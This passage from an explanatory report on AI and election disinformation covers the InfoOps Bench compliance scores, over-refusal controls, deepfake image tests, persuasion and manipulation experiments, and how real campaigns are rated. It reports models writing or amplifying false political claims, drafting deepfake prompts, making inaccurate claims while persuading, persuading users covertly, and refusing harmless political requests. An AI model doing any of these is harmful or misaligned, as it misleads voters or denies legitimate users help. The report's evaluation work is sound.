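Williams and colleagues also used plain requests. Only three of their 13 models explicitly refused more than 10% of the requests in any part of the test. Those models date from 2019 to April 2024, so the rates are now mainly of historical interest. In both studies, though, an operator usually wouldn't have had to get around a refusal.

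### Scoring the answers

InfoOps Bench produces far too many answers for people to read, so a judge, in this case the language model Mistral Small 3.1, scores them. It records whether an answer contains something that could be posted and whether the original claim is still in it. It then classifies the claim as amplified, if the model made it more harmful, preserved, if the model repeated it as given, or attenuated, if most or all of the harmful part has gone. The compliance rate is

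compliance = amplified + preserved

The judge scored 1,088 answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all of which contained a post. None amplified the claim, and about 484 preserved it, for a compliance rate of 44.5%. Another 385 attenuated it, and the remaining 219 must have been posts that left it out. The table shows the results of the same scoring for other models, as percentages of all answers.

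| Model | Wrote a post | Amplified | Preserved | Attenuated | Compliance | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.1 | 1.1 | 7.9 | 2.7 | 9.0 | 91.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.8 | 0.5 | 12.8 | 20.0 | 13.2 | 86.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 52.8 | 0.7 | 24.5 | 13.7 | 25.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 0.0 | 44.5 | 35.4 | 44.5 | 55.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67.4 | 17.3 | 44.4 | 2.1 | 61.7 | 38.3 |
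| Ministral 14B | 99.9 | 62.2 | 28.5 | 6.9 | 90.7 | 9.3 |

If writing any post counted as compliance, GPT-5.6 Sol would look as bad as Ministral 14B, even though Ministral 14B made most claims worse. The smaller Ministral 8B added an accusation about turning deadly pathogens into weapons that was not in the original claim.

How an assessor counts attenuated posts matters almost as much. A model asked to announce Venn's arrest might write that "questions are swirling" around her campaign, which an operator could still use. If each attenuated post counted as half a success for the operator, GPT-5.6 Sol would score 62.2% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 62.8%, shrinking the gap between them from 17 points to 0.6. Half is probably too harsh, given how the judge defines attenuation, but an assessor should publish the full breakdown so that readers can apply their own weights.

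The judge also makes mistakes. It agreed with human reviewers on 92.3% of compliance decisions, and on the exact severity 84.6% of the time. Suppose it gets 7.7% of decisions wrong in both directions. Then

measured rate = true rate × 0.923 + (1 − true rate) × 0.077

and Haiku's measured 9.0% would correspond to a true rate of about 1.5%, while GPT-5.6 Sol's 44.5% would barely change. Real errors probably cluster in borderline answers, so this isn't a proper correction. It does show that people should read the answers before anyone ranks the safest models by differences of a few points.

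Borderline answers are hard for other judges too. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared two judge models and found that their measurements of excessive refusal had a correlation of 0.990, but the correlation was only 0.356 on borderline harmful answers. Detecting refusals by searching for phrases like "I'm sorry" is also unreliable. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this method put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, while a judge found 20.9%, because the model often apologized and then answered anyway.

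A compliant answer may also be too clumsy to use. Williams and colleagues asked 2,340 people in Britain to sort election disinformation into human-written and AI-written items. On average, people mistook text from nine of the 13 models for human writing more than half the time, and the rate was highest for Llama 3, at 62%. Text that passes as human is useful to an operator, but it may not persuade anyone.

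### Checking for over-refusal

A model that refused every political request would get a perfect integrity score and be useless to a councillor's press officer. Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal. To measure it, Quelle and colleagues ran the same four requests with 50 uncontroversial facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics. They then calculated

discrimination = compliance on harmless claims − compliance on state-media claims

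A further control used 50 factual claims critical of China, for example that the Chinese military violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. A model that avoids these claims isn't protecting anyone from disinformation, because they are true. Figures in the table are rounded, so some differences are off by one.

| Model | State-media claims (%) | Harmless claims (%) | Claims critical of China (%) | Discrimination (points) |
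|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 34 | 96 | 78 | 63 |
| Kimi K3 | 25 | 88 | 24 | 63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 70 | 55 | 61 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 70 | 83 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44 | 95 | 77 | 51 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67 | 96 | 18 | 29 |
| Ministral 14B | 91 | 96 | 98 | 5 |

Haiku complied with only 70% of the harmless requests, so some of its high integrity score comes from general caution about politics. In the other 30%, Haiku sometimes refused, but it often wrote the post and added unrequested advice about journalism ethics. The judge scored this as attenuation, although a press officer could delete the advice in seconds.

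The discrimination score is useful for identifying models like Ministral 14B, which writes almost anything, but it doesn't show how often a model complies. GPT-5.4 Mini and Kimi K3 both score 63, even though GPT-5.4 Mini complied with more of the state-media claims and Kimi K3 refused more of the harmless ones. Someone choosing between them needs to know each model's compliance rate for both kinds of claim.

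The drop on claims critical of China was 78 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 64 for Kimi K3. It was only 7 points for GLM 5.2, also a Chinese model, so the pattern doesn't hold for every Chinese developer. The drop was 14 to 18 points for OpenAI's current models, probably because of general caution about disputed politics. Kimi failed to comply with about 152 of the 200 requests. A filter run by its developer, Moonshot, blocked 55 of them before the model could answer, so the filter accounts for roughly a third of the failures and the model's own behaviour for the rest.

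Quelle and colleagues conclude that political censorship makes some Chinese models look safer than they are. That is plausible for Kimi K3, but the control doesn't show how often the same censorship affected the main test. The claims in that test come from governments that rarely publish criticism of China, and DeepSeek V4 Flash still complied on two thirds of them.

The control in the British study is weaker because it changes the task as well as the subject. Its 50 harmless requests are questions about elections, whereas the malicious ones are for articles and posts. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral complied with the malicious requests, but each declined a harmless question because it lacked current information. Declining for that reason is sensible and isn't over-refusal.

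### Fake election images

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested chatbots and media generators between February and August 2026. Its researchers first posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories. In an interview, *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), co-author Lawrence Norden says all the chatbots disputed every conspiracy theory, even under repeated questioning. Half of their responses still contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. These results are compatible with InfoOps Bench, because a chatbot that won't agree with a falsehood may still write it up when asked.

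The image tests went much worse. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that every tool produced convincing false content, such as a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box and a federal memo about millions of ineligible voters. Most chatbots did refuse to draft a large batch of prompts for such images. Grok, the chatbot built into X, drafted them, with a note that its list of disallowed activities didn't include election disinformation.

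In an earlier test from 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories* found that four image tools produced election disinformation in 41% of cases. This can't show whether the problem has grown, because the later finding that every tool sometimes fails could be true at almost any failure rate.

The Brennan Center repeated its own image tests in October 2026, which allows a fairer comparison. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, found real safety improvements at only one of the companies behind the six generators. According to Ahmed, ChatGPT had begun answering election fraud requests with cartoons. Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order that it had refused to make in April, although it garbled some of the text.

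The study also shows why testing one version of one product can miss a problem. In the first round, a slower version of ChatGPT refused to remove a "fictional" label from a fake government memo, but the faster version removed it. OpenAI had fixed this by October. In another case, a tool from the video company Runway replaced the ballots in a fraud scene with ordinary mail, and Gemini put the ballots back. If each company had tested only its own tool, it could have recorded a partial success.

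A voter who sees one of these images may ask a chatbot whether it is real. When the researchers did so, most chatbots answered incorrectly, even about images they had generated themselves. Some attributed the fakes to real events and photographers. Since August 2026, a California law has required companies to attach data showing that AI made an image, but *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) found that most chatbots don't check for it. Norden says that Gemini did, and that it told users the data was only one piece of evidence. The law doesn't require one company's tool to be able to read another's label, so for now a chatbot's assurance that a picture is genuine is very weak evidence.

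### Training a model not to write propaganda

In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) asked three models to write propaganda articles based on statements taken from the news. A detector they trained labelled 99% of the articles from GPT-4o and Mistral Small 3 as propaganda, and 77% of those from Llama 3.1. A developer can try to change this behaviour by instructing the model not to produce propaganda, but doing so made almost no difference in this study.

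The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. They built 1,000 pairs of articles, each pair making the same point once as propaganda and once in neutral language, and compared three methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses only the neutral articles. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to favour the neutral article over its partner. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) does both at once, by adding a weighted penalty to the ordinary training objective:

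penalty = −log(*G* / (*G* + *B*))

Here *G* and *B* are the odds the model gives to the neutral and the propagandistic article. The penalty is 0.69 when they are equal and falls to 0.11 when *G* is nine times *B*.

| Version of Llama 3.1 | Articles classified as propaganda | Rhetorical techniques per article |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 77% | 24.1 |
| DPO | 28% | 5.3 |
| SFT | 14% | 5.7 |
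| ORPO | 10% | 1.8 |

The techniques include name-calling, loaded language and appeals to fear. The detector had also labelled 14.4% of Llama's deliberately neutral articles as propaganda, so the 10% left after ORPO may be mostly false alarms. When two people read 50 of those articles, one found a single case of propaganda and the other found none, which supports this explanation.

This is a large effect from a small training set, but the change is in the models' style. A calm, neutral article can still report an arrest that never happened, and the study didn't measure whether the models became less willing to write falsehoods. The reported results also don't cover legitimate persuasion. Training a model to avoid flag-waving and loaded language could easily make it worse at writing a campaign speech, so a developer who uses this method should test for over-refusal afterwards.

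### Why the scores can mislead

All the requests in InfoOps Bench are in English, and Quelle and colleagues expect compliance to be higher in other languages. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) shows one way to check this, which is to pair English requests with translations, in this case 100 requests with Somali versions. Only 15 pairs concern misinformation, so one changed answer would move the misinformation rate by almost seven percentage points. In a related test of factual answers, Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor* (2026) found that the Chinese model Qwen3.7 Plus confirmed in Russian that Romania had annulled an election but denied it in English and Romanian. But none of seven models showed a meaningful language difference on two questions about US elections. Assessors therefore can't apply a standard correction to English scores and have to test a model in the languages in which it will be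 used.

A refusal may also come from a separate filter rather than the model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* measures the two kinds of refusal separately on a set of difficult but harmless requests. A filter blocked 17.4% of the requests to Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%, so the filter caused 73.7% of the over-refusal. A company can change a filter overnight, which could raise or lower a model's score without any new training. The main results of InfoOps Bench can't distinguish the effects of filters from those of training.

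Each request in these tests is also a single attempt at a single post, but a real operator can try repeatedly and discard the failures. If software kept only the 9% of answers in which Haiku complied, a usable post would cost about 18 cents at the prices in the earlier cost example, still less than half the cost of writing it by hand. But a provider can easily notice and ban an account that triggers ten refusals for every post, and these tests don't measure bans. They also don't cover the planning documents, staff manuals and dashboards that operators have obtained from Claude.

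A high integrity score for a downloadable model applies only to the version its developer published, so it is weak evidence of what a determined operator could get from the model. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia report vulnerability scores from 5.75% to 80% across eight models and draw attention to "abliterated" models, which are open models that someone has altered to remove their refusals. Fine-tuning can also undo a safeguard that earlier fine-tuning added.

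Scores also go out of date quickly. The InfoOps Bench figures here are for the models it was testing on 26 July 2026. Claude Opus 5 complied with 13.2% of requests, compared with about 3% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, so a newer model isn't necessarily stricter.

### Stricter refusal and legitimate speech

Ahmed argues that companies should take extra care with elections, apply the same rules to every version of a product, and sometimes refuse a request outright instead of altering it. The argument is strongest for forged government documents and false voting instructions, because these have few honest uses and a correction may arrive after people have voted.

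In political writing generally, campaigners exaggerate, satirists invent things, and fact-checkers have to repeat false claims to rebut them. Refusing such requests broadly would hurt small campaigns that can't afford a writer, while a well-funded operator could switch to another model.

When operators are rare, a strict model inconveniences many honest users for each propaganda post it prevents. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 political requests come from operators, and that compliance matches the InfoOps Bench results. Haiku would write about 9 of the operators' posts and GPT-5.6 Sol about 45. But Haiku would also refuse or weaken 2,970 of the 9,900 honest requests, compared with 495 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is about 70 more honest users denied the answer they wanted for each additional post Haiku prevents. If operators sent one request in ten, the figure would be about six. These numbers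 overstate the burden, since some of Haiku's failures are only unwanted advice. Even so, a rule that makes sense for an account already under suspicion may be a poor default for everyone.

Stricter refusal can also favour one side. In the British study, the three models that refused most often were more likely to refuse requests from a right-wing persona than from a left-wing one. They were also more likely to refuse false stories about women than about men, and about Labour MPs than about Conservatives. A developer who tightens the rules should run matched requests from both sides before and after the change, because an average refusal rate would not show these differences.

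## Measuring whether AI-written falsehoods change minds

A false story that a model writes on request does harm only if it influences someone. Compliance rates don't measure that influence, so researchers test it with experiments on people. Most of these experiments, including the largest, measure whether a model can persuade people of a political opinion, which it may do with true arguments. Researchers tell the model to make people believe something false in only a few of them.

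### The standard experiment

Researchers recruit people online, often several thousand, and ask how strongly each one agrees with a statement, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then assigns the participants to groups at random. One group reads a persuasive text or talks to a chatbot with instructions to persuade. The control group reads nothing, or chats about a neutral subject. Everyone then rates the statement again, and

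effect = average final rating in the treatment group − average final rating in the control group

Because participants are randomly assigned to groups, outside influences such as the day's news should affect both groups about equally and cancel out. Some researchers contact participants again weeks or months later to see how much of the effect remains.

Experiments need large samples to detect small effects. If ratings have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 25 points, an experiment with 1,000 people in each group has a margin of error of about 2.2 points either way. Detecting a one-point effect reliably would take nearly 10,000 people in each group, although adjusting for people's first ratings reduces the number needed.

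When an experiment measures opinion on a 0–100 scale, an effect of ten percentage points means that the average rating rose by ten, which can happen without 10% of people changing sides. Other experiments measure the share of people who agree with a statement, so an effect of ten points means that ten more people in every hundred agree. The choice of measure can make the same effect look small or large. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment in which a single conversation about universal basic income shifted opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 0.49 points on a five-point scale or 21 percentage points in a hypothetical vote.

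An average change in belief can also mislead if it ignores direction. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of manipulative chatbot conversations with 1,035 people, reports that beliefs moved by nearly 16 points on average, with almost the same result for two different models. This average counts movement up and down alike, so inconsistent answers also increase it. The standardised effects were only about 0.15 to 0.17, which is usually considered small.

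### Early studies of GPT-3

The first experiments tested whether people could recognise machine-written falsehoods. In *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023) showed 697 people tweets on subjects such as vaccines and climate change. Participants correctly identified 92% of the false tweets written by people and 89% of those written by GPT-3. They also recognised 84% of GPT-3's true tweets, compared with 72% of the true tweets written by people, and they couldn't tell which tweets came from a machine. The study didn't measure whether anyone's view of vaccines had changed.

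*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) measured whether people agreed with the main points of AI-written articles after reading them, and used real propaganda for comparison. The researchers took six articles from covert campaigns that investigators had linked to Iran or Russia. To produce an AI version of each, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing the article's main point, along with three unrelated propaganda articles to imitate. One main point was that Saudi Arabia had committed to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border. In December 2021 they surveyed 8,221 Americans, who rated their agreement with some of the main points without reading anything and with others after reading an article.

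Among people who hadn't read an article on the subject, 24.4% agreed with its main point, compared with 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version and 47.4% of those who read the original. When a person discarded the two of the 18 GPT-3 articles that failed to make the point, agreement among GPT-3's readers rose to 45.6%, which was no longer significantly different from the figure for the original.

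With better prompts and only the best of three articles on each subject, GPT-3 reached 52.7% and beat the original propaganda. That figure probably overstates how persuasive the model is, because the researchers used the survey results to pick the best articles. An operator wouldn't have those results before publishing, and picking articles this way also favors ones that scored well by chance. Some of the six points were debatable rather than false, so the experiment measures how persuasive propaganda is more than how persuasive falsehoods are.

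### What makes a model persuasive

Larger models write more persuasive messages, but the gains shrink quickly. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, later published in *PNAS*, tested 720 short messages from 24 models on 25,982 Americans. The average effect was approximately

effect = 5.77 + 1.26 × ln(*N* / 37.9)

percentage points, where *N* is the number of parameters in billions. Each extra point therefore requires a model about 2.2 times as large. The larger models' advantage seemed to come from reliably writing coherent text that argued for the right side. The best models already did this perfectly, so making them bigger offered little further gain, and none was significantly more persuasive than messages written by people.

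*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) found that conversation is more persuasive than single messages like those. In three experiments, 76,977 people in the UK talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, so the gain may depend on the model and the format.

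Training after the initial stage affected persuasiveness more than model size did. Models given ten times as much computing power in initial training were 1.59 points more persuasive, whereas two releases of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would be most persuasive, and sent only that one. This raised the effect of a small downloadable Llama model from about six points to about nine, matching one version of GPT-4o. An operator could therefore run a persuasive chatbot without using a company's service or being monitored by it.

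Telling the model to supply facts and evidence had the largest effect, 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it only to be as persuasive as it could. Some methods that campaigners use, such as recasting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than telling it only to be persuasive.

Later experiments help explain why information works so well. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested models against people, including champion debaters. The debaters chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research, but the models still beat them by 4.6 points. On average, the debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held a model to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had since received extra coaching. It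 also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37.

AI models can also persuade people to give money. In one of these experiments, a model and professional fundraisers each asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and the model raised almost 15 pence more per person than the fundraisers did. The appeal was honest, so the result shows how well the method works but not whether people would act on a lie.

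### Whether personal information helps

Many people worry that AI will tailor falsehoods to each victim. The study most often cited for this, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants came to agree more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than when they debated a person who didn't have it.

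The study also expresses this result as 64.4%, which is easy to misread as the share of people who changed their minds. It comes from converting the odds into a probability:

1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 64.4%

When GPT-4 with personal data and a human weren't equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. If 20% of people would have ended up agreeing with a human opponent, the corresponding 81% increase in odds would raise that to about 31%.

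The estimate is also imprecise, since the true increase in odds could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 161%. Without personal data, GPT-4 wasn't significantly more persuasive than a person. Participants had to defend an assigned side, and their opinions tended to harden towards that side in every condition except GPT-4 with personal data. Avoiding this hardening may therefore explain part of GPT-4's advantage.

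Larger tests showed much smaller effects. Across several methods, Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that personalisation added only 0.43 points on average and never more than one point. Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from personalisation. By contrast, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* that people rated messages matching their political ideology as more persuasive and were willing to donate slightly more to politicians who used them. But someone who already agrees with a message can find it persuasive without changing their opinion.

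The best estimate is that adding a voter's demographic details to a prompt makes the message slightly more persuasive, though closer targeting could have a stronger effect. The MEK-linked operation had thousands of posts by a real activist and access to people who trusted him, and none of these experiments gave a model the same resources.

### Whether persuasive models say more false things

A model can tell people falsehoods while persuading them of a reasonable policy. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims using a model whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. They found that 81% of the claims were accurate, but accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. When the more persuasive version of GPT-4o was told to supply information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

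The number of inaccurate claims rises faster than the percentage, because more persuasive models also make more claims. In the average condition, a model made 5.6 claims and 16% were inaccurate, or about 0.9 per conversation. In the conditions that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, it made 22.1 claims and 29.7% were inaccurate, or about 6.6 per conversation, which is about seven times as many.

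Across all conditions, false claims gave no extra persuasive advantage once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. When they told one model to use made-up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose slightly, but it didn't become more persuasive. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* quotes David Rand, who worked on the research, as saying that lies aren't more compelling than truth. A likely explanation for the inaccurate claims is that a model pushed to produce more and more evidence runs out of good evidence.

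Accurate claims don't seem to have much of an advantage either, because listeners rarely notice errors. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and how much participants felt the persuader had lied. Participants were also as likely to feel they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

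The same problem appeared in experiments on real elections. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, had models argue for leading candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, report that about six minutes with a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That was roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. Although the models had instructions to stick to facts, those arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims. A campaign using a chatbot could therefore spread misinformation without knowing it.

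### When the model has instructions to deceive

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), directly tests deception by AI. Each of 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true. A fact-checking model rated 91% of these theories false. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory, and the participant rated it again.

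The table shows the results when the chatbot was told to argue for the theory. Changes in belief are in points on a 0–100 scale.

| Model | Change in belief | Claims rated false |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
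| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

Standard GPT-4o was about as good at raising belief in the theories as at lowering it, so arguing for the truth gave it no clear advantage on average. The models that lied most weren't the most persuasive, though three models are too few to show a pattern. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored its instructions and argued against the theories. This suggests that a developer can build a capable model that is much harder to use to promote such theories, and that several developers hadn't done so.

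Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut its effect by about two thirds. It didn't really argue for the theory in 15% of those conversations, but its effect was also weaker in the other conversations. Most of the remaining effect came from true but misleading statements. For example, a chatbot could tell a voter that police visited Clara Venn's office and that one of her donors later won a council contract, without mentioning that the police came about a burglary.

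Participants also wrote mock social media posts before and after talking to the four newest models. Three of the models raised belief in the theory considerably, but none produced a statistically significant rise in the share of participants willing to post in favour of it. People may partly believe a rumour and still be reluctant to repeat it in public, which limits how far a campaign can rely on them to spread it.

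These results probably overstate the effect on an average person, because all participants began undecided about the theory they discussed. No comparison group discussed a neutral topic, although earlier experiments of this kind found almost no change in such groups. In the last experiment, the prompts allowed the four newest models to invent evidence, so those figures are a poor guide to what the models do in ordinary use.

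Deception can involve pressure as well as false claims. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish rational persuasion, which offers reasons and evidence for a person to examine, from manipulation, which deliberately bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason. They tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, in conversations about public policy, investments and health. They told one version of the model to use manipulative techniques such as inducing fear or guilt. They gave another version only a hidden goal and told it not to deceive. The comparison group read one-sided information cards instead of talking to the model.

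In the conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the first version's replies contained manipulation, compared with 8.8% of the second's. Both versions changed beliefs more than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change and attacks on other groups with more, though these are only correlations. An assessor therefore can't estimate how effective a model is by counting its manipulative phrases. The model had its strongest effects on investment decisions and its weakest on health. Participants in India responded differently from those in Britain and America on most measures.

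### How long the effects last

Most of the initial effect disappears, but some of it can last for months. One month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues retained 36% to 42% of the original change. The peer review file for the voter study reports that about one third of the effect remained after a month.

The longest follow-up comes from the experiments with expert debaters. After five to ten months, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. If the effect kept shrinking by about 60% a month, almost none of it would be left after ten months. The decline therefore seems to slow down, although the comparison is rough because the monthly rate and the long-term results come from different experiments. The boost to charitable giving was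 no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

None of these figures shows how long people go on believing a deliberate falsehood. Costello and colleagues corrected the false claims as soon as each experiment ended, and belief in the conspiracy theories then fell below its starting level. Goldstein and colleagues also told their participants afterwards that the articles came from propaganda sources. Most real victims get no such correction, so they might believe a falsehood for longer, but experimenters can't ethically leave people deceived to find out.

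### From the laboratory to a campaign

Researchers pay participants to read or talk, which a campaign usually can't do. To see how much this matters, Velez and colleagues built a working chatbot service and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. Participants spent the first four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, some used a version secretly instructed to argue against their opinion of universal basic income, but only when the subject came up naturally. Others used an unmodified version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

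Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 that the single open conversation produced. It shifted the hypothetical vote by one percentage point, which wasn't statistically significant.

Part of the reason was that the chatbot rarely found an opening. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants never saw it do so, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about economics. The effect on people whom the message reached can be estimated by dividing the average effect by how much the secret instructions raised the share of people reached:

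0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This is only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so lack of exposure isn't the whole explanation. The hidden messages were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Longer or more frequent messages would have been easier to notice. Even at this length and frequency, participants rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the unmodified version and were less willing to keep using it.

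This is strong evidence that a company would struggle to change many minds by secretly adjusting its chatbot's instructions, but weaker evidence about planted falsehoods. A voter who asks whether police arrested Clara Venn has already raised the subject, so the chatbot doesn't need to steer the conversation toward it. The experiment also covered only one policy, and its participants knew they were in a study that might expose them to persuasion.

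Laboratory participants also rarely hear from the other side. In an election, opponents, journalists and friends all offer competing accounts, and people can ignore a message or stop reading. A simple calculation shows how quickly an effect can shrink. Suppose that a false report of Venn's arrest lowers support for her by ten points among people who read it in an experiment. If 5% of voters come across the report, a quarter of those read it, and a third of the effect remains on polling day, the average fall is

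10 × 0.05 × 0.25 × 0.33 ≈ 0.04 points

This leaves out anyone who hears the story from a friend, and a campaign aimed at a few hundred people in a close race could still matter.

Laboratory results can also understate a campaign's effect because an operator can publish the same claim in many forms over several months, whereas Goldstein and colleagues tested a single article. The eight-week experiment offers little evidence that repetition builds up a large effect. Participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. However, those conversations contained only brief persuasive remarks, and repeating a full conversation might work differently. *Talk2AI* (2026) provides data for studying this, from people who discussed the same subject with the same model over four weeks.

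Trust in AI may also affect how easily people are persuaded. In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users were harder to persuade. Hidden persuasion also had a somewhat larger effect on people who trusted the chatbot, but that difference could easily be due to chance. An operator's chatbot can become less persuasive once people are suspicious of it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT argued against common misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased.

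The biggest gap in this evidence is the effect of apparent consensus. Each experiment exposes a person to a few articles or one chatbot at a time, and none tests what happens when thirty accounts posing as neighbours, all controlled by one operator, separately mention that Venn has been arrested.

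## Estimating the effect of real campaigns

Unlike experimenters, investigators of a real campaign can't choose who reads a falsehood. They usually start with a pile of posts and have to work out afterwards who saw them and whether it mattered. Four quantities are easy to confuse:

- Output is what the operation publishes, such as posts, articles and videos.
- Reach is the number of real people who see it.
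- Change in belief is the difference between what those people now think and what they would have thought without it.
- Change in events is the difference in what happens, such as the result of a vote or the fate of an aid package.

Each is harder to measure than the one before, and a large number for one doesn't imply a large number for the next. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* describes a campaign by Stoic, a political marketing company in Tel Aviv that used OpenAI's models to write articles and comments. Meta removed 510 fake Facebook accounts linked to it, and about 500 accounts followed its Facebook pages.

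Researchers have rarely measured how much a real operation changed people's beliefs. Gregory Eady and colleagues attempted it in a 2023 paper in *Nature Communications* on the Internet Research Agency's Twitter campaign before the 2016 US election. They surveyed almost 1,500 Americans twice in 2016 and matched their answers to the posts that could have appeared in their feeds. One percent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and most of the people exposed were already strong Republicans. The study found no measurable relationship between exposure to the posts and changes in attitudes or votes. A sample of that size can't rule out a small effect, and the study covered only one of the platforms the agency used.

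### The Breakout Scale

Most public reports on AI-enabled campaigns summarise how far a campaign spread using the Breakout Scale, which the investigator Ben Nimmo devised for the Brookings Institution in 2020.

| Category | What has happened |
|---|---|
| 1 | The operation posts on one platform, and its material stays in the community where it first appeared |
| 2 | It posts on several platforms without leaving those first communities, or it spreads to new communities on a single platform |
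| 3 | It spreads to new communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Its material leaves social media, and mainstream news outlets carry it |
| 5 | Celebrities or other very prominent people amplify it |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or it calls for violence |

Nimmo later became principal investigator on OpenAI's intelligence team. Axios' *OpenAI deactivates ChatGPT accounts linked to Iranian disinformation operation* (2024) quotes him distinguishing an operation that posts online from one that becomes influential by reaching an audience. OpenAI's early ratings reflected that distinction. The Record reported in May 2024 that none of the first five operations OpenAI exposed scored above two.

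The table below gives some of the ratings since then. The older Iranian cases come from four OpenAI publications: its report on the International Union of Virtual Media (IUVM), *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation*, *Iranian influence nexus* (2025) and *STORM-2035* (2025).

| Operation | Rated by | Category | What investigators saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| IUVM, Iran | OpenAI, May 2024 | 2 | Accounts on three platforms with 10, 76 and 274 followers |
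| Storm-2035, Iran | OpenAI, August 2024 | Low 2 | Few or no likes, shares or comments on most posts |
| Accounts tied to both | OpenAI, February 2025 | Low 2 | A small number of tweets and articles |
| Storm-2035 after its return | OpenAI, June 2025 | 1 | Typically 150 to 350 views per tweet and no likes |
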